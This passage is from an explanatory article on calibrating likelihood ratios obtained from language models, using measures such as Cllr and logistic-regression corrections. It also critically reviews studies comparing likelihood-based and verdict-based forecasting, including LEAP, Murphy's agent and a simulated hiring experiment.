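A quicker check, which needs no grouping, is to average the ratios over the cases where the hypothesis is false. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer show that this average must be exactly 1 if the ratios are calibrated. The average weights each ratio P(e | h₁) / P(e | h₂) by P(e | h₂), so the denominators cancel and leave the sum of P(e | h₁) over all possible evidence, which is 1. In the example, the average over the configuration errors is (12 × 10 + 140 × 1 + 48 × 0.1) / 200, or about 1.32, so the model overstates its evidence. The inverse ratios should likewise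 average 1 over the cases where the hypothesis is true, and here they average 2.2.

### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

Forensic scientists face the same problem with software that compares voices, glass fragments or handwriting. A common measure in several of these fields is the *log-likelihood-ratio cost*, or Cllr. van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, define it in a form equivalent to this:

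Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over cases where h₁ is true + average of log₂(1 + LR) over cases where h₂ is true]

LR is the system's likelihood ratio in favour of h₁. Under an even prior, the posterior for h₁ would be LR / (1 + LR), and log₂(1 + 1/LR) is the negative logarithm of that posterior. The cost of a case is therefore high when the ratio would leave the truth with little probability. For a case where h₁ is true, the costs are:

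| Likelihood ratio | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1 | 3.46 | 6.66 |

Exaggerating a ratio from 10 to 100 lowers the penalty by only 0.13 if the ratio favors the true hypothesis, but raises it by 3.2 if the ratio favors the false one. The penalty is infinite when a true hypothesis gets a ratio of zero, which is another reason to set a floor on likelihoods.

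A perfect system has a Cllr of 0, and one that always answers 1 has a Cllr of 1. The model in the server example has a Cllr of 1.09, so a user with an even prior would do better to ignore it. Its answers still contain some information, since ratios of 10 are more common among real hardware faults. Replacing 10, 1 and 0.1 with the observed ratios of 2.5, 1 and 0.625 lowers the Cllr to 0.98. The reduction of 0.11 is the part of the original score due to bad calibration, and the remaining 0.98 reflects how poorly the answers separate the two causes. Forensic scientists make this split with an algorithm called *pool adjacent violators*, which finds the best correction that keeps the answers in their original order.

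Both parts are needed, because a system that always gives a likelihood ratio of 1 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish between the hypotheses. There is no general threshold for a good total Cllr. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated systems and found Cllr values between 0.0002 and 0.98 for speaker recognition alone, depending heavily on the recordings. Cllr is most informative for comparing two prompts or two models on the same cases.

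Cllr also gives equal weight to both kinds of error and assumes an even prior, so a good score can hide poor performance at other priors. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) reports a very good Cllr of 0.0225 for a system that compares glass. But when the log prior odds were −3 or lower (1 to 1,000, assuming the usual base-10 scale), the system did worse than always reporting a likelihood ratio of 1. Anyone looking for rare events should calculate the measure at the prior they will use. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) describes a version of Cllr that works for any number of classes, not just two.

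### Learning a correction

The observed ratios in the server table are already a simple correction: when the model's ratio is about 10, use 2.5. With few labelled cases it is safer to fit a formula with only two adjustable numbers:

corrected log ratio = a × model's log ratio + b

Setting a below one has the same effect as tempering, and b removes a constant lean towards one hypothesis. The usual way to choose a and b is *logistic regression*, a method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with an adjustment for the proportion of true cases in the data.

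A correction always looks good on the cases used to fit it. The figure of 2.5 matches the 30 and 12 cases perfectly because it was calculated from them. The danger grows with the number of groups. If one narrow range of answers happens to contain a single hardware fault and no configuration errors, its observed ratio is infinite. That ratio incurs no penalty on the fitting data, but the penalty is infinite the first time a configuration error falls in the same range.

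The user should fit the correction on some of the labelled cases and calculate the Cllr on the others, which should resemble the cases the system will be used on. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer fitted corrections on speech comparisons from a 2008 evaluation and tested them on more than ten million comparisons from a 2010 evaluation. Across 25 combinations of recording length, logistic regression gave an average Cllr of 0.376, compared with 0.370 for the best possible correction. This suggests that corrections can carry over to new data, at least when the task stays the same.

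The number being corrected doesn't have to be a likelihood. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, estimate whether a model that is partway through a maths problem will reach the right answer. Their raw material includes scores such as the model's uncertainty about its next token. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. Collect many solutions and label each one by whether its final answer was correct. Every partial solution gets the label of the finished one.
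2. Divide the scores into ranges, and count how often each range occurs in successful and in failed solutions.
3. Add a small constant to every count, so that an empty range doesn't produce a likelihood of zero, and divide by the total for that label. The results are P(score | success) and P(score | failure).
4. When a new partial solution arrives, look up the likelihoods for its score and update the running probability of success.

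With a constant of 1, the top row of the server table would have likelihoods of 31/203 and 13/203, a ratio of 2.4 instead of 2.5. The same procedure would work for typicality scores. A user could record the difference between a log's two scores and learn from past failures what likelihood ratio a three-point difference corresponds to.

Song and colleagues divided their data by question, so that solutions to the same question were never used for both fitting and testing. Otherwise the system could have learned that a particular question is hard. A user with several documents about each server failure should likewise keep all the documents about one failure in the same set.

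In all nine main settings, the learned likelihoods gave a better Brier score than a moving average of the raw scores, by 0.01 to 0.18. But in eight of the nine, they were worse than the best standard alternative at ranking successful solutions above failed ones. One would expect this, since a correction can make scores better calibrated without adding information. The learned likelihoods also did not always have a better Brier score than a stronger baseline that calibrated only the last score.

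Song and colleagues' update treats successive scores as independent evidence, although each partial solution contains the one before it. They acknowledge that this assumption is false. A correction fitted to single items can't fix this overlap, so a user who combines several items should also test the combined ratio on labelled cases.

### Repeating, rewording and comparing models

Without labelled cases, a user can still measure how much the answers depend on things that shouldn't matter. Suppose the log line gets these ratios:

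| Change | Likelihood ratios for a hardware fault |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, five separate calls | 5, 6, 6, 7, 6 |
| Five wordings of the prompt | 2, 4, 6, 9, 3 |
| Configuration error described first | 3 |

Taking all the rows together, a range of 2 to 9 for the ratio is more realistic than the first row's estimate of about 6, which is specific to one prompt. To reduce the effect of answer order, Plečko and colleagues averaged token probabilities over every possible order, or over 120 random orders when there were more than 120.

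Nafar and Venable changed their prompt in several ways, such as removing the request for reasoning, and the overall results for eighty networks stayed the same. That is reassuring for anyone choosing a prompt, but some individual probabilities could still have risen while others fell, cancelling out in the overall results. A learned correction applies to one model and one prompt, so it must be tested again if either changes.

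If several models learned from much the same text, their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes a program that diagnoses patients by counting how often each disease appears alongside the patient's symptoms in large collections of training text. On one set of questions it got 52.7% right, while the language model OLMo Instruct 7B got 54.9%. The two may have reached their answers differently, but the result shows that a system can do nearly as well on these questions using only the frequencies in text. Those frequencies reflect what people write about, so if medical writers dwell on a dramatic but rare symptom, every model trained on their articles may overestimate its likelihood.

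Five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 provide only about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, by the formula for correlated estimates. A user with labelled cases can measure this correlation by checking whether the models make errors on the same logs. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if one model gives a ratio of 6 and another gives 1/2, at least one of them is wrong.

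Labelled cases also show which model works best in a field. In Nafar and Venable's tests of older models, GPT-4o did best on medical networks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on engineering and Gemini 1.5 Pro on business. Claude's probabilities tended to be too extreme and Gemini's not extreme enough, so a correction fitted to one would have been wrong for the other.

### Evidence that never recurs

Likelihood ratios can be tested even when a piece of evidence, such as a leaked memo about a merger, is too unusual for anyone to count how often it appears before mergers that go ahead. The test groups items by their ratio, so the items can differ in other ways, as the 42 logs with a ratio of 10 could in the server example. A user can pool memos, court filings and interviews about past mergers, and check whether the items with a ratio of 10 were ten times as common before mergers that went ahead as before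 those that fell through.

However, the pooled result is an average, so a model could overstate the strength of memos as evidence, understate that of court filings, and still look calibrated overall. Splitting the cases by type of evidence would reveal this but leave fewer cases in each group. Some questions, such as whether a particular AI system is conscious, have no settled past cases. For these questions, a user can only test the likelihoods for coherence and stability, and report a range of posteriors.

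Likelihoods about future events are also hard to score, because each is a *conditional forecast* of what will happen if something else is true, and only one of the conditions comes true. Suppose a model gives a 0.8 probability that a company's share price will rise if a merger is approved and 0.2 if it is blocked. The regulator approves the merger and the price rises. This outcome supports the first number but can't test the second. If the correct probability for a blocked merger was 0.7, the likelihood ratio should have been about 1.1 instead of 4. Detecting that error would take many similar cases, some approved and some blocked.

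Success at ordinary forecasting doesn't show that a model's likelihoods are accurate either. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the models of the time did significantly worse on them. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on such questions. The institute is working on a benchmark that should measure this better.

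One of its methods uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which a computer can replay the same situation any number of times. This supplies the missing frequencies under every condition. Loading a saved game and changing one thing measures what that change causes, but Bayes' rule depends on what usually accompanies the change. If weak players tend to start wars, the likelihood of losing given a war should include the effect of their weakness. To measure that likelihood, a tester would run many complete games, sort them by whether a war broke out, and count the losses in each group.

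## Studies that compare likelihoods with verdicts

Even inaccurate likelihoods are worth asking for if they lead to better answers than the same model's verdicts. Few studies have compared the two directly, and their results conflict. Chen and colleagues got better forecasts from likelihoods, but Murphy got better ones from verdicts. Amin reported large savings from likelihoods in a simulated hiring task.

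A fair comparison gives both methods the same model, documents and prior, so that the only difference is whether the model is asked for likelihoods or a verdict. Chen and colleagues come closest to this in a test on 60 questions.

### Forecasts that improved with likelihoods

Chen and colleagues tested their system, LEAP, on 347 questions. Of these, 157 are forecasts from a benchmark called FutureX. The other 190 ask for existing facts that take a lot of searching to find, such as which cathedral fits a list of clues. In all, 295 questions have a fixed list of possible answers and 52 ask for a number.

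For each question, a search agent collected a set of documents for both methods to use. The verdict method put all the documents into a single prompt and asked for the forecast. LEAP had the same model judge each document separately, then combined the judgments with a prior. The table gives the results for the questions with a fixed list of answers.

| Model | Correct answers, verdict → LEAP | Brier score, verdict → LEAP |
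|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.4% → 64.1% | 0.231 → 0.237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.7% → 65.4% | 0.233 → 0.234 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.3% → 61.0% | 0.264 → 0.252 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.7% → 68.7% | 0.274 → 0.210 |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 63.1% → 71.3% | 0.297 → 0.192 |

Every model answered more questions correctly with LEAP, with gains ranging from about 5 to about 24 out of 295 questions. The Brier score improved clearly for two models and slightly for a third, barely changed for Gemini, and got slightly worse for DeepSeek. LEAP helped most where the verdicts had scored worst.

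Chen and colleagues ran everything five times and found that the results varied little. But all five runs used the same questions, so they don't show how much the results would change with new ones, and an advantage of 5 questions in 295 could easily be luck.

They explain the uneven Brier scores by saying that verdicts put too much probability on one answer, which improves the score when the answer is right and hurts calibration when it is wrong. But the calibration figures they cite come from GPT-5.4-mini, whose Brier score improved a lot. They don't show what happened with DeepSeek or Gemini.

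On the 52 numerical questions, the improvement also varied by model. The error measure runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the error as a share of the true value. It fell from 0.54 to 0.02 for GPT-5.4-mini, but only from 0.128 to 0.117 for Grok. An average error as large as 0.54 probably reflects gross failures, such as answers in the wrong units, more than poor judgment about the evidence.

### The same prior and the same budget

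Besides asking for likelihoods, LEAP has the advantages of an explicit prior and more computation. Chen and colleagues tested both as explanations for its results, using GPT-5.4-mini on a subset of 60 questions. They gave the verdict method the same prior and then a similar number of tokens.

| Method | Tokens per question | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 5,733 | 0.269 | 0.184 |
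| Verdict with LEAP's prior | 6,521 | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| Verdict with LEAP's prior, average of two answers | 11,753 | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| LEAP, judging each document once | 5,869 | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| Full LEAP | 11,508 | 0.206 | 0.088 |

The prior and the second answer account for 0.019 of the 0.063 improvement in the Brier score. The other 70% must come from something else in LEAP. The version that judges each document once is especially informative because it beats the verdict with the same prior while using fewer tokens.

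How LEAP combines its judgments also seems to matter. Chen and colleagues tried a *linear opinion pool*, which averages probability distributions instead of multiplying likelihoods. Its Brier score was 0.239, better than the verdict's but worse than LEAP's. This fits the earlier hiring example, in which averaging failed to accumulate evidence.

Much of LEAP's benefit comes from lower confidence in wrong answers. On the 60 questions, the measure of overconfidence fell from 0.317 to 0.150. One question was about when someone had published a piece of writing, with four possible dates. LEAP had no usable documents, so it gave each date a probability of 25%, while the verdict method gave 63% to a wrong date.

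On the forecasting questions in the subset, the Brier score fell from 0.284 to 0.214, about as much as on the whole subset, so the fact-finding questions do not explain the result. Chen and colleagues also report that LEAP's advantage grows as the time until the event increases from 7 days to 30 and 60. That finding is weaker, because dividing 60 questions into three groups leaves few in each, and the fact-finding questions do not concern future events.

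The Brier scores can be used to compare methods within this study, but they don't show how good either method is. The paper's formula divides by the number of possible answers, so equal probabilities for all answers would score 0.25 on a question with two answers and 0.19 on one with four. LEAP's 0.206 is better than the first score and worse than the second. Chen and colleagues do not report what equal probabilities would have scored on their questions.

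### Very small samples in the second experiment

Chen and colleagues also applied LEAP to documents that four other search programs had collected. The improvement looks larger here, with the overall Brier score falling from 0.481 to 0.316. They describe these overall scores as averages across the four programs, but don't say how many questions each program answered.

The percentages make it possible to work this out. The table shows the smallest samples that fit the reported accuracy of each program:

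| Search program | Questions | Correct with verdicts | Correct with LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeerFlow | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Hermes | 21 | 8 | 10 |
| OpenClaw | 18 | 3 | 4 |
| MiroFlow | 27 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 86 | 32 | 36 |

These counts also reproduce the overall figures. The reported overall accuracy of 37.21% for verdicts is 32/86, whereas a simple average of the four programs' accuracies would be 35.4%. Weighting the four Brier scores by the same counts gives the reported overall scores of 0.481 and 0.316.

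So LEAP probably got only four more questions right out of 86. The fall in the Brier score is more impressive and occurred with all four programs. But most answers were wrong under both methods, so lower confidence alone could improve the score a lot.

### Forecasts that got worse with likelihoods

Murphy built a forecasting agent that searches the web for up to ten steps. At each step it updates a written record of a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and any unanswered questions. The probability is a running verdict, because the model writes it after reading the evidence.

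Murphy compared this with Bayes' rule on 80 questions by replaying the same sequence of evidence through eight methods based on typicality scores. The methods differed in how much earlier evidence the prompt included and whether it contained the new evidence in shortened form.

The main measure is the *Brier Index*:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score))

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 50. The results were:

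| Method | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's running verdict | 70.38 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| Best likelihood method | 65.73 | 0.117 | 0.103 |
| Prior alone | 63.08 | 0.136 | 0.117 |

The likelihoods contained some useful information, since the best method improved on the prior. But the verdicts improved on the prior's Brier score by about two and a half times as much.

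Because Murphy tuned the tempering on these same 80 questions, the gap would probably be larger on new questions. But 80 questions is a small sample, and Murphy gives no confidence interval for the gap. For a different comparison on the same questions, the 95% interval for the difference in Brier scores was −0.012 to 0.029. The gap of 0.030 between verdicts and likelihoods is just outside that range, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

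The two methods may have used different models. The likelihoods came from Gemini 3 Flash. Murphy used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which costs four times as much per token, for most of the agent experiments, but doesn't specify which model produced the verdicts in this one. Even if it was Pro, the difference in models probably doesn't explain most of the 4.65-point gap. When each model ran the complete agent on about 400 questions, Pro scored only 0.9 points higher than Flash (73.2 versus 72.3), although Flash could be worse at rating typicality than it is at forecasting.

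The verdicts also had the advantage of evidence that suited the agent's way of reasoning, because the agent chose its searches to answer its own open questions. Searches designed for a likelihood method might have targeted different evidence, such as documents that would be common under one outcome and rare under the other.

### The claimed saving in hiring

Amin reports that likelihoods reduced the cost of hiring decisions by 34%, but the experiment involved no real applicants or employers. The résumés and phone screens were simulated, and each combination of decision and quality level had a fixed cost.

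The 34% compares the full system with a weak baseline, in which GPT-4o rates each résumé from 0 to 10 and the employer interviews everyone with at least a 7. Other rows of Amin's results make the advantage look smaller:

| Method | Total cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o rating, interview at 7 or above | $856,000 |
| GPT-4o rating, with the threshold tuned to reduce cost | $782,000 |
| Majority vote of five models | $698,000 |
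| Likelihoods from GPT-4o alone | $688,000 |
| Likelihoods from five models, no phone screens | $641,000 |
| Likelihoods from five models, full system | $562,000 |
| Full system with a flat prior | $794,000 |

The full system saves 19% compared with the vote of five models. The saving falls to 8% without phone screens, which the voting method couldn't use. Even the 8% does not isolate the effect of asking for likelihoods instead of verdicts, because the likelihood system also receives the exact prior that generated the applicants and chooses actions using the table of costs. Amin did not test the obvious alternative of telling the models the prior, asking for posterior probabilities and applying the same cost table.

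The totals also appear to contradict the cost table, which charges $150 for a phone screen at every quality level. There are two ways to read it:

- If a phone screen can be the final step, the employer could screen all 1,000 applicants and stop there, for $150,000. This would be far cheaper than Amin's best result.
- If the employer must eventually interview or reject everyone, each of the roughly 250 applicants in the "phone screen" state costs at least $2,500, or about $625,000 in total. Screening everyone first would bring the minimum to $775,000, but Amin reports $612,000 for that policy.

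Neither reading fits the reported results. The paper also includes an unfinished calculation that still contains the words "Let me recalculate". It first says that an interview is worthwhile if the applicant has at least a 1.75% chance of being qualified, then changes the costs and gets 5.88%. Until someone repeats the experiment with a consistent cost table, the 34% should not count as evidence for asking for likelihoods.

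### Bayesian updating without likelihoods

Some seemingly relevant work does not compare likelihoods with verdicts. In the *AutoDiscovery* example described earlier, the model first gave the hypothesis a probability of 0.96. Its verdict then fell to 0.51, while the system's explicit update gave 0.74.

In the explicit update, the system repeatedly asks the model whether it believes the hypothesis, both before and after showing it the evidence, and pools the answers. This update doesn't use likelihoods, because the system never asks how probable the experimental result would be if the hypothesis were true or false. If the two sets of answers are the same size, pooling them amounts to averaging 0.96 and 0.51, which gives 0.735.

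This makes the update more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate. The verdict of 0.51 implies that the experiment had a likelihood ratio of about 23 against the hypothesis, and 0.74 implies about 8. Deciding which ratio is closer to the truth requires judging the experiment itself.

Asking a model to do the Bayesian reasoning itself is different from asking it for likelihoods or verdicts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. According to Murphy's summary, most of the prompts made almost no difference, and those that asked for explicit Bayesian reasoning made forecasts worse.

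This result is a reason not to add "use Bayes' rule" to a prompt for a verdict. A model that follows such an instruction has to invent a prior and likelihoods and then do the arithmetic, and a mistake in any of these can spoil an otherwise good forecast. The result is weak evidence about systems that obtain the prior from data and do the arithmetic in a program, and the models tested are also old.

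*Position* (2026), by Papamarkou and colleagues, argues that Bayesian methods are useful in a program that coordinates several models and tools, even if they don't improve forecasts. The program has to decide which tool to call, which model to trust and when to stop gathering information. For these decisions it needs a probability that it can update after each result, along with the losses from acting and from waiting. A verdict written in prose is a poor substitute for that probability, because the program can't calculate how much another tool call should change it.

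Papamarkou and colleagues leave open where the likelihoods come from. A program could learn them from past answers with known outcomes, or calculate them by dividing a verdict by its prior. Murphy cites their paper as a reason for testing likelihoods, but the scores in that test came straight from a model, and tempering was the only correction learned from past cases. The poor results are stronger evidence against those scores than against Bayesian coordination in general.

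### Why the results disagree

The studies by Murphy and by Chen and colleagues used different questions, models, priors, prompts and verdict methods, so their conflicting results cannot be attributed to any single difference. Their additional tests make some explanations more plausible than others.

Likelihood methods depend more on an explicit prior than verdicts do. On the 60 questions, adding the prior improved LEAP's Brier score by 0.075 and the verdict's by 0.018. Without the prior, LEAP did worse than the plain verdict.

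Murphy's benchmark, ForecastBench, draws half its questions from prediction markets. The rest are about data series, such as share prices and sports records, and have no market price, so the likelihood methods started from a probability of 0.5. For some of these questions, 0.5 is a very poor starting point. Historically, the answer was "yes" for 99% of the questions about swimming world records, but for only 1% of those about whether a chess player's rating would rise by at least 1%.

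The evidence then has to make up for the missing base rate, which is hard with tempered typicality scores. In Murphy's best method, the most extreme pair of scores changes the odds by a factor of 21 to the power 0.35, or about 2.9, so moving the probability from 0.5 to 0.01 would take at least five pieces of evidence that strong.

A rough calculation suggests that a better prior might have scored higher on its own than the best likelihood method did. Murphy reports that among all 200 questions from the same date, market prices scored 81.4 on the market questions and historical base rates scored 56.7 on the others. Averaging the corresponding Brier scores and converting back gives a Brier Index of about 66.7. Replacing the base rates with 0.5 gives about 62.3, close to the 63.1 for the prior in the replay. The 80 replayed questions may have a different mix, but the effect is large enough to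 make the prior one of the most likely causes of the conflict.

**The quality of the verdicts**

LEAP was compared with a model that read everything once and answered. Murphy's likelihoods were compared with the forecasts of an agent that revised its forecast after each search and kept an organised record of the evidence. Without this record, the agent's Brier Index fell by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4 it rose by 0.4, a difference small enough to be chance.

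With the Gemini models, the record alone accounts for about half the gap between verdicts and likelihoods. LEAP might have had a smaller advantage over a verdict method that included such a record. Chen and colleagues did test asking for a second answer from the same prompt, but that is not a substitute because it doesn't help the model organise the evidence.

Typicality, which Murphy asked for, is hard to judge for forecasts. A news article from October doesn't result from an event in December, so the model has to imagine all the ways the event might come about and guess how often such an article would precede each one. "No" is also often a broad outcome, covering everything from a near miss to an event that was never likely.

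LEAP's support labels and extracted values avoid most of this difficulty, because producing them is more like giving a small verdict on one document than estimating how often a state produces the evidence. LEAP's success therefore supports judging documents separately and adding an explicit prior more than it supports asking for P(e | h).

In Murphy's experiment, one item is all the text from a search step, which may include several web pages that support different conclusions. Giving them all a single score loses information. LEAP's items are individual passages, so it can label each one separately.

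Murphy's shortened evidence provides a partial test. The table compares methods that differ only in whether the text was shortened:

| Earlier information in the prompt | Brier Index, full text | Brier Index, shortened text |
|---|---|---|
| Summary from the agent's record | 64.93 | 65.13 |
| Earlier search results | 63.08 | 65.18 |
| Both | 64.29 | 65.73 |

Shortening raised the score in all three cases, by 0.2 to 2.1 points, and helped most where the full prompts would have been very long. But even the best of these scores is well below the verdict's 70.38, and summarizing a mixed set of pages still leaves the evidence mixed.

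Double counting overlapping evidence harms likelihood methods, but it probably isn't the main reason the studies conflict. Even without grouping documents by source, LEAP had a better Brier score than the verdict. Murphy's best methods gave the model the findings from earlier searches and also used tempering, but still did worse than the verdict.

All five models in Chen and colleagues' main test are relatively cheap or old by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model may be better at weighing many documents at once, which would leave less for LEAP to improve. However, the gains across the five models don't show a clear trend. Grok gained the most from LEAP and also had the most correct answers with it, while DeepSeek gained little.

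Verdict-based forecasting has become harder to beat. In April 2026, the best AI entry on ForecastBench scored 67.9 on a difficulty-adjusted version of the Brier Index, according to the leaderboard that Murphy reproduces. The median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 70.9. Alexander reported that AI forecasters have since caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Chen and colleagues note that even recent systems with elaborate search and calibration usually have a model read the collected material as a whole and write the forecast.

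One experiment could separate several of these explanations. It would test three methods on a strong current model, using the same forecasting questions, documents and historical base rates for each. The methods would be a verdict with an organised record, LEAP's labels for individual passages, and typicality scores for those passages. If the labels beat the typicality scores but not the verdict, for example, the format would explain part of Murphy's result, and the weak verdict baseline would explain part of Chen and colleagues' result.
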